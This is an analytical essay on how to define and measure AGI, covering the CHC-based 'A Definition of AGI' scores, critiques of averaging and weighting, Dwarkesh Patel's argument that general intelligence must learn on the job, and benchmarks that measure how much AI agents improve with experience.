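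### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which comes from psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. Researchers gave many different tests to many people and used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores rose and fell together. If people who remember word pairs well usually remember stories well too, both tests probably draw on the same underlying ability.

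*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as having three levels. The bottom level contains more than 80 narrow abilities, and the middle level contains 16 broad ones, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. The top level is a single general factor, *g*, included because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Hendrycks and colleagues based their ten abilities on the middle level and made each worth 10% of an "AGI Score".

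"A Definition of AGI" uses some human tests almost unchanged. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, hearing only "right" or "wrong", and the rule changes without warning. A model that makes fewer than 15 errors earns one percentage point. For other abilities, the paper uses school exams or existing AI benchmarks. It lists tasks rather than providing a fixed dataset, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. Anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may give different scores.

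| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding rules, adapting to changed rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, most images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Made-up facts, some tests of fluency |
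| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music, some voice skills |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

These scores are out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and there seems to be no published score for any model released in 2026.

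Newer models would probably do better on some of the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their adaptation test to ARC-AGI-3 and their rule-finding test to Chollet's earlier puzzles. But these two tests are worth only five points together, and GPT-5 already had two of those points, so a system that mastered everything Chollet tests might score just three points higher than GPT-5.

Autonomy counts for even less. Planning is worth one point, and the definition puts systems that can operate indefinitely on their own in a separate category, "Self-Sustaining AI". Aguilera Briones notes that the definition doesn't make clear whether answering prompts is enough to meet it.

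### What the memory tests ask

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn and retain new information from recent experience. The tester presents the information in one session and asks about it in another, usually after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experiences. External tools such as internet search must be off.

Four of the ten points are for linking previously unrelated things. For instance, the system is introduced to several invented people and later has to say which one is the botanist, or it learns a named procedure for cleaning data and has to apply it a week later. One of these four points is for following a user's preferences without a reminder, such as always using the Oxford comma. Another three points are for remembering the gist of a 3,000-word story, a film or earlier conversations. The last three are for recalling details exactly, such as a phone number,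 a limerick or a circuit diagram.

The memory tasks would be ordinary for a person. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on them because their weights were frozen, so nothing the tester had presented carried over to a new session.

Even a perfect score would be limited evidence that a system learns from use, because most of the points are for recall. Only the two for procedures and preferences require the system to change how it does later work based on what it was told. A bookkeeping system could remember every client's name and last week's conversations without getting any better at spotting mistakes.

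### Long inputs and document search

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for ways of using one strength to hide a weakness. Their main example is the long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of material at once. A developer can paste in a whole codebase or months of correspondence, and the model then seems to remember it. In their view, this takes a lot of computing power, strains the model's attention, and doesn't scale to work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

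Their other example is document retrieval, in which software searches a collection and adds relevant passages to the model's input. This reduces made-up facts, but they argue that it hides two problems: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own that updates with experience. They suggest that a real memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

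The complaints about cost and scale are reasonable, but they are about engineering, and cheaper, longer context windows would weaken them. The tests are also less strict than this discussion suggests. They check what a system remembers regardless of where it stores the information, and a notes file can reliably store a phone number. Hendrycks and colleagues don't settle whether a notes file built into the harness counts as an external tool. If it doesn't, an ordinary assistant with saved notes could earn several of the ten points without any change to its weights.

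### Whether 90% is nearly AGI

A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero for memory storage scores 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. It is not AGI under the official rule, which requires 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case and say that a form of "amnesia" would severely limit such a system despite its high score. They recommend publishing the score for each ability as well as the total.

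Few people will apply the official rule strictly, though, because 100% is a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. A perfect score requires competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus and the ability to generate short videos. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it represents mastery of everything tested, not a college education. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's coauthors, used 95% as the threshold in a forecast accompanying *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). A system could reach that threshold with half the points for memory storage, but not with none.

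The average also affects how people describe progress, though it doesn't measure how hard the remaining points are to get. Khoja and Hiscott conclude from GPT-5's 57% that AI is about halfway to AGI and that the rest will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. The essay *Continual Learning* instead treats the zero for memory as a reason nobody can predict when AGI will arrive.

A historian whose amnesia prevents her from forming new memories may still explain the causes of a war and follow a difficult argument, and most people would still call her intelligent. But she couldn't keep up with her field or hold most jobs. Similarly, the 90% system could reasonably be called intelligent, even generally intelligent, but it would not match the versatility of a well-educated adult, which this definition requires.

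### Averages and minimums

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for a complete failure. He combines the ten scores with a generalised mean:

*M* = (average of *s*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s* is the score in each ability, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores matter more. The formula gives the geometric mean at 0 and the harmonic mean at −1, and it approaches the lowest score for very large negative values. Fourati's own measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. He replaces any zero with one millionth so that the formula still works.

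The first two columns of results apply his formula to invented systems. The GPT-5 column starts from an earlier total of 58%.

| Method | Nine perfect scores, zero for memory storage | 40% in every ability | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 40% | 58% |
| Geometric mean | 25% | 40% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 38% | 40% | 24% |

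Fourati's measure ranks a system that is mediocre at everything slightly above one that is perfect at everything except storing memories. This ranking is hard to accept, since the second system would be far more capable at almost any task that fits in one session. The measure is also very sensitive near zero. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0% to 30%, its average would rise by three points, but its score on Fourati's measure would rise from 24% to about 55%.

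Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10% and 18%. That agreement was probably a coincidence, because ARC-AGI-2 tests reasoning, not balance across abilities. Claude Opus 5 has since scored over 90% on it. Nobody seems to have tested Opus 5's memory in this way, but if it can't store memories either, it can't score above 38% on Fourati's measure.

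His criticism of the average is still sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest part, which is inconsistent with measuring it by adding up scores. The same problem occurs within each ability. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning includes a zero for adapting to changed rules, and its 6 out of 10 for hearing includes zeros for rhythm and music.

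If general intelligence required a minimum score in every ability, a blind lawyer would fall short in visual processing, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. A minimum makes sense only for abilities that a mind can't do without, so those who defend one for memory storage have to show that a mind can't do without it.

### Equal weights

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that being unable to retain anything is a more serious failure than being slow. A slow system can still learn and reason, given time, but a system that retains nothing can never build on experience, however fast and knowledgeable it is today. Giving all ten abilities equal weight counts the two failures as equally serious.

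He proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability is tied to the general factor in people, adjusted for how much other abilities depend on it. His illustrative version gives reasoning 14%, memory storage 7% and speed 6%. But these weights make the problem worse, because the system with no memory storage now scores 93% instead of 90%, and GPT-5 rises from 57% to about 64%.

This is probably because such weights reflect differences between people. Almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so we can learn very little from the data about a mind that can't. Reynolds's argument about building on experience is better than his numbers, and it supports making memory a requirement rather than adjusting its weight.

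The weights also depend on how one divides the list. Reynolds describes storage and retrieval as parts of a single broad ability in CHC theory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined them, leaving nine equally weighted abilities, a system that failed completely at storage, and only at storage, would lose half of one-ninth of the total and score about 94%.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth and to reflect their "agnosticism" about which ones matter most in AI, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Aguilera Briones points out that although CHC theory is independent of AI, the choice of tests and weights for machines is not, so a century of research on people can support the list of abilities without supporting the 57% score.

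### Human abilities in a machine

CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machines may vary differently. A person with full marks in mathematics would almost certainly remember a phone number two days later, but GPT-5 couldn't. A test result also supports fewer conclusions about a machine than about a person. Someone who does well on Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test, will probably reason well elsewhere, because people's scores on it predict their performance on many other tasks.

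Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this prediction may not hold for AI, so they treat the matrices only as a measure of abstract reasoning. This is a reasonable answer, since the ten abilities can serve as a checklist of what educated people can do even if a machine's abilities are organised differently. But a checklist needs much broader testing than a theory does, because success on one item is now only weak evidence of success on another.

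The checklist is also incomplete. Jolakoski and colleagues note that CHC theory includes touch, body movement and physical coordination, which the AGI definition leaves out. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or moving parts. That aim is defensible, and DeepMind's levels also exclude physical tasks, but the ten abilities don't consistently fit it. They include how natural a system's voice sounds, how quickly it reacts to a signal and how many circles it can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds.

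## The argument that general intelligence must learn on the job

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ability to store new memories a tenth of the weight in their AGI Score. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers the inability to learn from use a much more serious failing than that weight implies, because he thinks a system must learn from use to do a whole job.

### What a new editor learns

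Patel (2025) first made the argument in June 2025, after spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post online and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. The bigger problem was that the models didn't get better, and all he could do was reword their instructions. His human editors did get better, because they noticed what the audience responded to, learned his tastes and thought about how to improve their work.

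The models did improve within a single session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph became useful. This improvement was gone by the next session.

Patel concludes that people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements with practice, and less because of their raw intelligence. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that people often count fast learning on the job as part of intelligence. If so, Patel's complaint is more relevant to AGI than he suggests, because a model that can't learn this way is less intelligent as well as less useful.

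In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) extended the argument to what developers can teach a model before release. A biologist told him at a dinner that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this reply misses why people hire biologists. The trained model would fit the way one lab prepares its slides, and the lab's next small task would need another round of training. A job contains a hundred such tasks a day, which differ from person to person and day to day. Patel infers that no predefined set of skills can automate even one job.

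This inference is too hasty, because a fixed set of skills can cover a changing set of tasks. Someone who can read and follow instructions can do many things nobody trained her to do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview. He said developers train models on many tasks so that the models will generalise, not to cover every task in advance. He remembered giving an early language model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, although it had never seen that exact problem.

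Patel's argument therefore needs a narrower premise, that many jobs depend on knowledge or skills that even the most able newcomer can't pick up from the day's instructions. The editor's feel for one audience is a good example.

Patel also sees a dilemma in AI companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, this training is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. But he admits that it makes sense to teach common tools once instead of separately for every customer. This removes most of the dilemma, since a company would teach them this way even if its models learned quickly, just as people who can learn on the job still go to school.

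### Three claims about learning

Patel describes AGI as, for example, a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition doesn't mention learning. He thinks a system needs learning to reach AGI, which is different from thinking that learning is part of what AGI is. People in this debate make three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Learning is necessary.** No system will become able enough to count as AGI unless it learns from use. This is a prediction, and a system that did the jobs without learning would refute it.
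- **Learning earns credit.** Learning from use is an indicator of general intelligence, so other evidence can make up for its absence.
- **Lack of learning disqualifies.** Learning from use is a defining criterion, so a system without it isn't AGI, even if it can do every job.

Patel's examples are all about work that models do badly, so they support the claim that learning is necessary to do such work well, but not the claim that a model that doesn't learn should be disqualified however well it performs. If a model with frozen weights edited his podcast as well as his editors do, his complaint would no longer apply.

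Patel doesn't think learning is sufficient either. He expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, and that he will still be saying AGI needs something more. He defends moving the goalposts this way by saying that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. This is reasonable as long as the standard remains whether AI can do the jobs, and only the list of missing abilities changes. But Patel has guessed wrong before about what is missing, and learning is his current best guess.

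### Learners instead of finished experts

Richard Sutton wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. On an October 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objected to the term "continual learning" because he thinks all learning is continual. In his view, people and animals always act and learn at the same time, and only recent AI made anyone think of learning as a separate phase. He and Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience instead of from people.

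Their main argument rests on the "big world hypothesis", which says that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent believes about it is an approximation that needs constant updating. Wang made a similar assumption when he defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. If the hypothesis is true, it is a good reason to think learning is necessary, since even a much larger model would eventually be wrong about something that matters. But it doesn't establish who has to do the updating or how often, since a developer who retrains a model every month is also updating an approximation.

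Sutton's statement that learning is a central part of the mind could support disqualification, but he presents it as the ordinary view and doesn't argue for it. He also says that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which sounds more like partial credit than disqualification. It is unclear how anyone could check that fraction, and Sutton now has a company that depends on the part he says language models lack.

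Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said that "a human being is not an AGI" on Patel's podcast in November 2025, in an interview summarised by The Decoder. He meant that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. The success of pre-training, the initial training on vast amounts of text, had led people to expect an AI that could do everything immediately. Sutskever would rather build the equivalent of a superintelligent 15-year-old who is eager to start work. According to a chapter title in Patel's transcript, Safe Superintelligence's model will learn from deployment.

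This is the best argument for counting the ability to learn as evidence of general intelligence. A brilliant 15-year-old can't do most economically valuable work, but few people would deny that she has general intelligence. If a machine learned as well as she does, it would seem wrong to withhold the term AGI until it had finished training as an accountant, a surgeon and a lawyer. OpenAI's Charter would withhold it, because its definition requires systems to already outperform people. But the example shows only that a good learner shouldn't be disqualified for lacking skills, which leaves open whether a skilled system must also be able to learn.

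Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and now chairman of Google DeepMind, comes closer to ruling out systems that can't learn on the job. He thinks an AGI must have every cognitive ability that people have, according to Mint's October 2026 profile, *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Learning from experience is one of those abilities, so a system without it would fall short, just as a system that couldn't reason would. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April Hassabis named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems. He still expects AGI within a few years, so he evidently thinks these problems will be solved soon.

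Hassabis has also proposed a test that doesn't require learning from use. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A system with frozen weights could pass in one very long session, even if it remembered nothing about it the next day.

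### Whether a skill includes keeping up

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", makes the stronger argument that having a skill, in the everyday sense, includes being able to adapt when the world changes. MaNa is a professional player of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. When people say that he can play the game, they also mean that he could adapt to an opponent who tried something nobody had ever seen, though he might lose the first five games.

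The author contrasts MaNa with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster, the game's top league. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games and then, by the post's figures, played against itself for 60,000 years. To compare this with human practice, the author deliberately overestimates how much professionals play. Suppose they turn professional at 35 after playing 16 hours a day since birth:

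35 years × 16/24 ≈ 23 years of play

60,000 / 23 ≈ 2,600

So people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. More realistic assumptions would make the ratio larger. Someone who turned professional at 20, after playing six hours a day for ten years, would have played for only 2.5 years in total, which makes the ratio 24,000.

These ratios compare amounts of play, not calendar time. Many copies of a program can play at once, so 60,000 years of games can take far less time than that. The post also compares only experience and leaves out what each side knew at the start, which Chollet calls priors. This omission makes both sides look like better learners than they are, because AlphaStar had imitated human games and people already know things like how to plan and judge distance before they touch the game. Amodei makes this point about language models, which start from random weights, whereas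 evolution has already given a newborn's brain a lot of structure. He places their training somewhere between evolution and individual learning.

The ratio also describes only how AlphaStar learned before its weights were frozen, and its opponents kept learning afterwards. According to the post, some top players suspect that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because each region has only 200 Grandmasters, who met the program repeatedly and worked out how to beat it. The author expects a best-of-five match played in one sitting to favour an AI, and a best-of-100 match played over a month to favour a person. The players' theory is anecdotal, and a win rate can also level off because a program now faces equally strong opponents. But ordinary players did find reliable ways to beat OpenAI Five within days, so the prediction about long matches is plausible.

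The claim about what "skill" means is harder to accept. A pianist whose amnesia prevents her from forming new memories might still play beautifully and follow a singer who slows down unexpectedly. Most people would say that she can play the piano, although she will never learn another piece. In everyday usage, "skill" seems to require adapting during a performance, but not lasting improvement from one performance to the next. Models with frozen weights can already adapt to some extent in context. In ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, usually in fewer actions than the human baseline.

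Lasting improvement is necessary when the same opponents return or the work keeps changing. The author thinks nearly all human occupations meet one of these conditions. This probably exaggerates how many jobs change rapidly, but enough jobs meet the conditions to support the claim that most jobs require learning. The argument supports disqualification only if one accepts the stronger meaning of "skill".

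The post also sets a higher standard for learning than Patel does. In the comments, the author argues that even if AI systems could learn continually, they would still learn far too slowly. Some skills leave very little data to learn from. Recordings of psychotherapy, for example, are so scarce for privacy reasons that even professors struggle to show their students how it is done. A system that updated its weights every night would be learning from use, but if it needed thousands of sessions to learn what a trainee learns from ten, it would not be general in the author's sense.

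### New theorems from frozen models

One premise of the post is that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific, technical, medical or academic field, despite billions of prompts a day. The author takes this as a sign that language models barely generalise beyond their training data. A commenter with a doctorate in philosophy disagreed at the time, saying that Claude had raised a clever objection to an idea for a paper, one the commenter was fairly sure nobody had published. An objection in a private chat is weak evidence, though, because nobody else can easily check that it is new.

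The mathematics of 2026 is much stronger evidence. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) describes a flurry of news about dozens of esoteric theorems "falling to AI". Its author had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, and at first took this news as a clear refutation, but it turned out to be more ambiguous on closer inspection. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October, Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* still reported this as a claim, so it should not yet count as an established result.

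The post's premise is almost certainly false now, even without the Navier–Stokes proof. One correct and original theorem, however minor, is enough to refute it, so the premise could be true only if every one of the dozens of reported theorems were wrong, already known or really the work of people.

Novelty therefore doesn't require learning from use, at least in mathematics. A model can go beyond its training data during one session without retaining what it did. This removes one of the post's reasons for thinking that models with frozen weights can't be general. It doesn't affect the argument about changing conditions, because a proved theorem doesn't change the way a StarCraft opponent's tactics do. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, but Hassabis told a conference in Dublin that other sciences need "real-world loops", in which researchers form a hypothesis, run an experiment and check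 whether they were right. A long research programme repeats this many times, so a researcher who forgot each result could contribute little.

### Notes and long inputs instead of new weights

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in August 2025 with *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He argues that language-model systems will of course learn continually, but not in the way people do, and he thinks Patel is judging a machine by how closely it resembles a person. He compares the AI industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a Boeing 737. He writes that models already pick up context very quickly and that ChatGPT's memory feature had become much better for him. He expected the more powerful models of the next 18 months, to February 2027, to make this "appear magical".

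Lambert also believes that existing systems are AGI and that AGI doesn't have to replace human workers, so he and Patel disagree about the definition as well as the technology. A reader of Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, pointed out in a comment that they are also arguing about different things, because Patel means lasting changes to the model, while Lambert's "memory" is closer to in-context learning.

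*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that defends a similar position, gives a practical reason not to update a model's weights during use. Developers who try it generally run into catastrophic forgetting, or find that a day's experience contains too little useful data for more than a tiny change. The essay proposes that context and memory can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes". Its suggestion for training models to use their memories better is an untested sketch.

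Patel's best-known argument against notes is an analogy. A student tries to play the saxophone for the first time, fails and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel strengthened the analogy by imagining an unlimited line of students. However long the line, he says, no text they could write would let the last one play well on the first attempt. For the same reason, he doubts that an AI can do whole jobs as competently as people if it can carry experience between sessions only in text files.

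The analogy fits language models poorly, though he is surely right about beginners on the saxophone. Playing an instrument is a physical skill, which makes it unusually hard to teach in writing, and the students start with no ability. A model starts each session with everything it learned in training. It is more like an experienced saxophonist who joins a new band every night and reads notes on how that band plays. With good notes, the saxophonist could play quite well.

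Patel's experience with essay-writing suggests the same. The model improved once its input included a few paragraphs he had rewritten. If he had saved fifty of these and included them each time, the model should have recovered much of that improvement without changing its weights.

His other example is more convincing. Claude Code compresses long sessions into summaries. It often reversed a code improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better summaries would fix some of these mistakes, but a summariser still has to guess what will matter later.

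Amodei thinks broad training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he isn't certain and says there may be gaps. His main evidence is programming, where he says people who use Claude Code rarely complain that it hasn't spent a year at the company.

Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that, for programming, reading the code into its context gives a model everything a person would have had to learn on the job, which might take a new engineer six months. Earlier in the interview, he had suggested that a future AI video editor could similarly find what it needs by going through Patel's previous interviews and the history of his edits, reading what people say online and questioning Patel and his staff. This partly answers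 Patel's objection, because many jobs leave more of a record than he allows. It doesn't help with knowledge that nobody has recorded and nobody can explain when asked.

A model can also take in only a limited amount at once. Amodei estimates that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. If a million tokens equal a week on the job, six months would take about 26 million. Patel objected that maximum input lengths had barely grown in two years and that models make worse use of very long inputs. Amodei regards both as engineering problems.

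If Amodei is right, a system can have the abilities he describes without learning beyond the session, but someone who includes learning in the definition of AGI could still say that such a system isn't AGI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, makes the more limited claim that models at roughly the current level would have a transformational impact even without continual learning. But a technology can transform an economy without being AGI, as electricity did.

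### Retraining on experience from use

Developers can also collect experience from many users and train the next version on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, described this approach in reply to Patel. In the scenario, the company trains its model further every week, and eventually every day, on more and more data from real work. Kokotajlo suggests judging the AI agents as a group instead of individually. The group might need 1,000 times as much data as a person to learn a skill, but it could have tens of thousands of copies gathering data.

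If a person learns a task in 30 days, agents that learn 1,000 times more slowly need 30,000 days of experience. A group of 10,000 copies can collect that much in three days, so the group learns the task ten times faster than the person.

This works only if the copies are all learning the same thing. Ten thousand bookkeeping agents could soon learn to handle a new tax form, but only one of them works for the client who records fuel under travel, so only that one can learn the client's habit. The biologist's slides are similar, because the difficulty lies in how one lab prepares them. Kokotajlo mentions war as another exception, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars to learn how to win one.

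Retraining can teach skills that are common to many workplaces, and notes can preserve local facts that are easy to put into words. Patel's argument is strongest for skills that are both local and hard to describe, such as an editor's sense of what one audience finds funny. The disagreement depends largely on how much of an average job consists of such skills, which nobody in this debate has measured.

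A developer could try to teach them by training a separate set of weights for each client. Greenblatt thinks this would already solve Patel's podcast problems, and that no company has yet made it easy to use. In general, he sees two obstacles: models are worse than people at judging whether their own work went well, and they learn less from each example. He thinks both are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also thinks something else usually holds AI back, since in 2025 agents still couldn't match what a software engineer does in three hours.

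Another obstacle is the computing power needed to run separate versions of a model. By Patel's rough estimate, a large model runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once with the same weights. A big company could send enough requests to its own version, but one person with a private version might need over 100 times as much computing power per request. Low-rank adaptation needs less because it leaves the shared weights alone and adds a small set of trainable ones. Transformer compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, because it can adjust a model's existing skills but can't give it very different ones.

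If people at the company choose the examples, design the practice tasks and decide when to retrain the model, they are doing much of the learning for it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve and absorb the results without overwriting what it already knew. By this standard, a collection of agents that managed its own training, as Kokotajlo imagines, would deserve much more credit for learning than a model whose developers release an update every month.

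### How much a lack of learning should count

If a system with frozen weights and a good notes file did every office job for a year, including jobs whose rules changed halfway through, it would refute the claim that systems must update their weights to do such work. If its notes improved its later work, it would also have learned from use. Someone could then disqualify it only by insisting that learning means changing the weights. None of the arguments from work supports that definition, since an employer doesn't care where the improvement is stored.

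Now suppose the system did equally well without notes. This is harder to imagine, because it would have to relearn every client's habits each morning, quickly enough that nobody minded. If it managed this, Patel would have to count it as AGI by his own definition. Wang would not even call it intelligent. It would fall short of Hassabis's definition because it would lack an ability that people have, but an evaluator would need a task to reveal this. She could teach it something that left no written trace and ask for it a week later.

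Failure to learn from use can therefore reasonably count as strong evidence against AGI today, because no system without this ability has come close to doing most jobs. Treating it as an automatic disqualification also requires accepting either a definition like Wang's or the view that AGI must have every human mental ability.

Credit for learning should also depend on results. A model whose weights change every night might be getting better at its job or forgetting last month's corrections as it absorbs this month's. In an October 2025 interview quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy complained that you can't just tell an agent something and expect it to remember. Many products now save what users tell them, but a saved correction should count as learning only if the agent makes fewer mistakes afterwards.

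## Tests of whether AI agents improve with use

An evaluator can test whether a system improves with experience by running it through the same tasks twice. In the stateful run, the system carries its conversation, notes or files from one task to the next. In the stateless run, it starts every task afresh. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. A system can score high without having learned from earlier tasks, and its scores can rise because later tasks are easier. Comparing the two runs largely cancels out these effects, since whatever makes a task easy or hard for that system affects both.

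### A stronger model that learns less

Suppose two invented models answer questions about a company's records, for an average score of up to 100.

| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless score | 70 | 30 |
| Stateful score | 73 | 51 |
| Gain | 3 | 21 |
| Room to improve (100 minus stateless score) | 30 | 70 |
| Normalised gain (gain divided by room) | 10% | 30% |

The company should still choose the strong model, which scores 73 to the weak model's 51, but the weak model learned much more from the earlier questions. Normalising divides a model's gain by the largest gain it could have made, because a model already scoring 95 cannot gain 21 points. It can also exaggerate how much strong models improve, since going from 90 to 95 is a normalised gain of 50%.

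*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case with real models. A model has to explain a mysterious story after asking up to 20 questions of a partner who knows the answer. After seeing six other stories and their solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 44.4 out of 100, the highest of the five models, but it scored 41.6 on the same test stories without seeing those examples. Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 24.5 to 37.1, the only gain that was statistically distinguishable from zero.

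### Six kinds of work with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) is designed to measure gain from experience. It has 301 tasks in six series, each with a hidden regularity that should help with later tasks once a system discovers it. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should improve performance.

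The last column of this table shows the normalised gain calculated from the published totals of the top-ranked system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation kept in the input.

| Series | Tasks | What a system can discover | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | 23% |
| Mapping radio channels from scans | 90 | Which channels exist, including those now silent | 24% |
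| Estimating survival with an invented disease | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five studies | 7% |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 | What the tables and columns contain | 25% |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent | 3% |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows for each kind of product and city | 71% |

The database contains Amazon product reviews, but the designers disguised its structure. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. A system may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A wrong answer scores zero, and a correct one scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, so a system that needs three queries scores 0.8. After question 20, the designers change some of the tables, and the system has to detect that part of what it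 learned is out of date.

Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.21 on these questions when it started each one from scratch and 0.55 when it kept its experience. It gained about 0.35 out of a possible 0.79, or 44%.

The bug-fixing series may be a less pure test of learning because both projects are public. Models may have seen the code in training, which would raise the stateless score and leave less to discover during the test.

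### Whole conversations against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues compared several ways for an agent to retain experience. Plain in-context learning keeps the whole conversation in the input for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Mem0 software extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. ACE maintains a playbook and updates it after each task. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows.

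The table gives the original results and those on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026. A reward of 0% equals GPT-5.4's stateless score and 100% is the maximum, so a system that does worse than stateless GPT-5.4 has a negative reward. The normalised gain compares each system with its own stateless run.

| System | Reward, paper | Gain, paper | Reward, leaderboard | Gain, leaderboard |
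|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| Whole conversation, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | 18.5% | 24.1% |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | 14.8% | 22.4% |
| Whole conversation, Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 10.4% | 15.6% |
| Whole conversation, Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 15.5% |
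| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | 5.7% | 12.0% |
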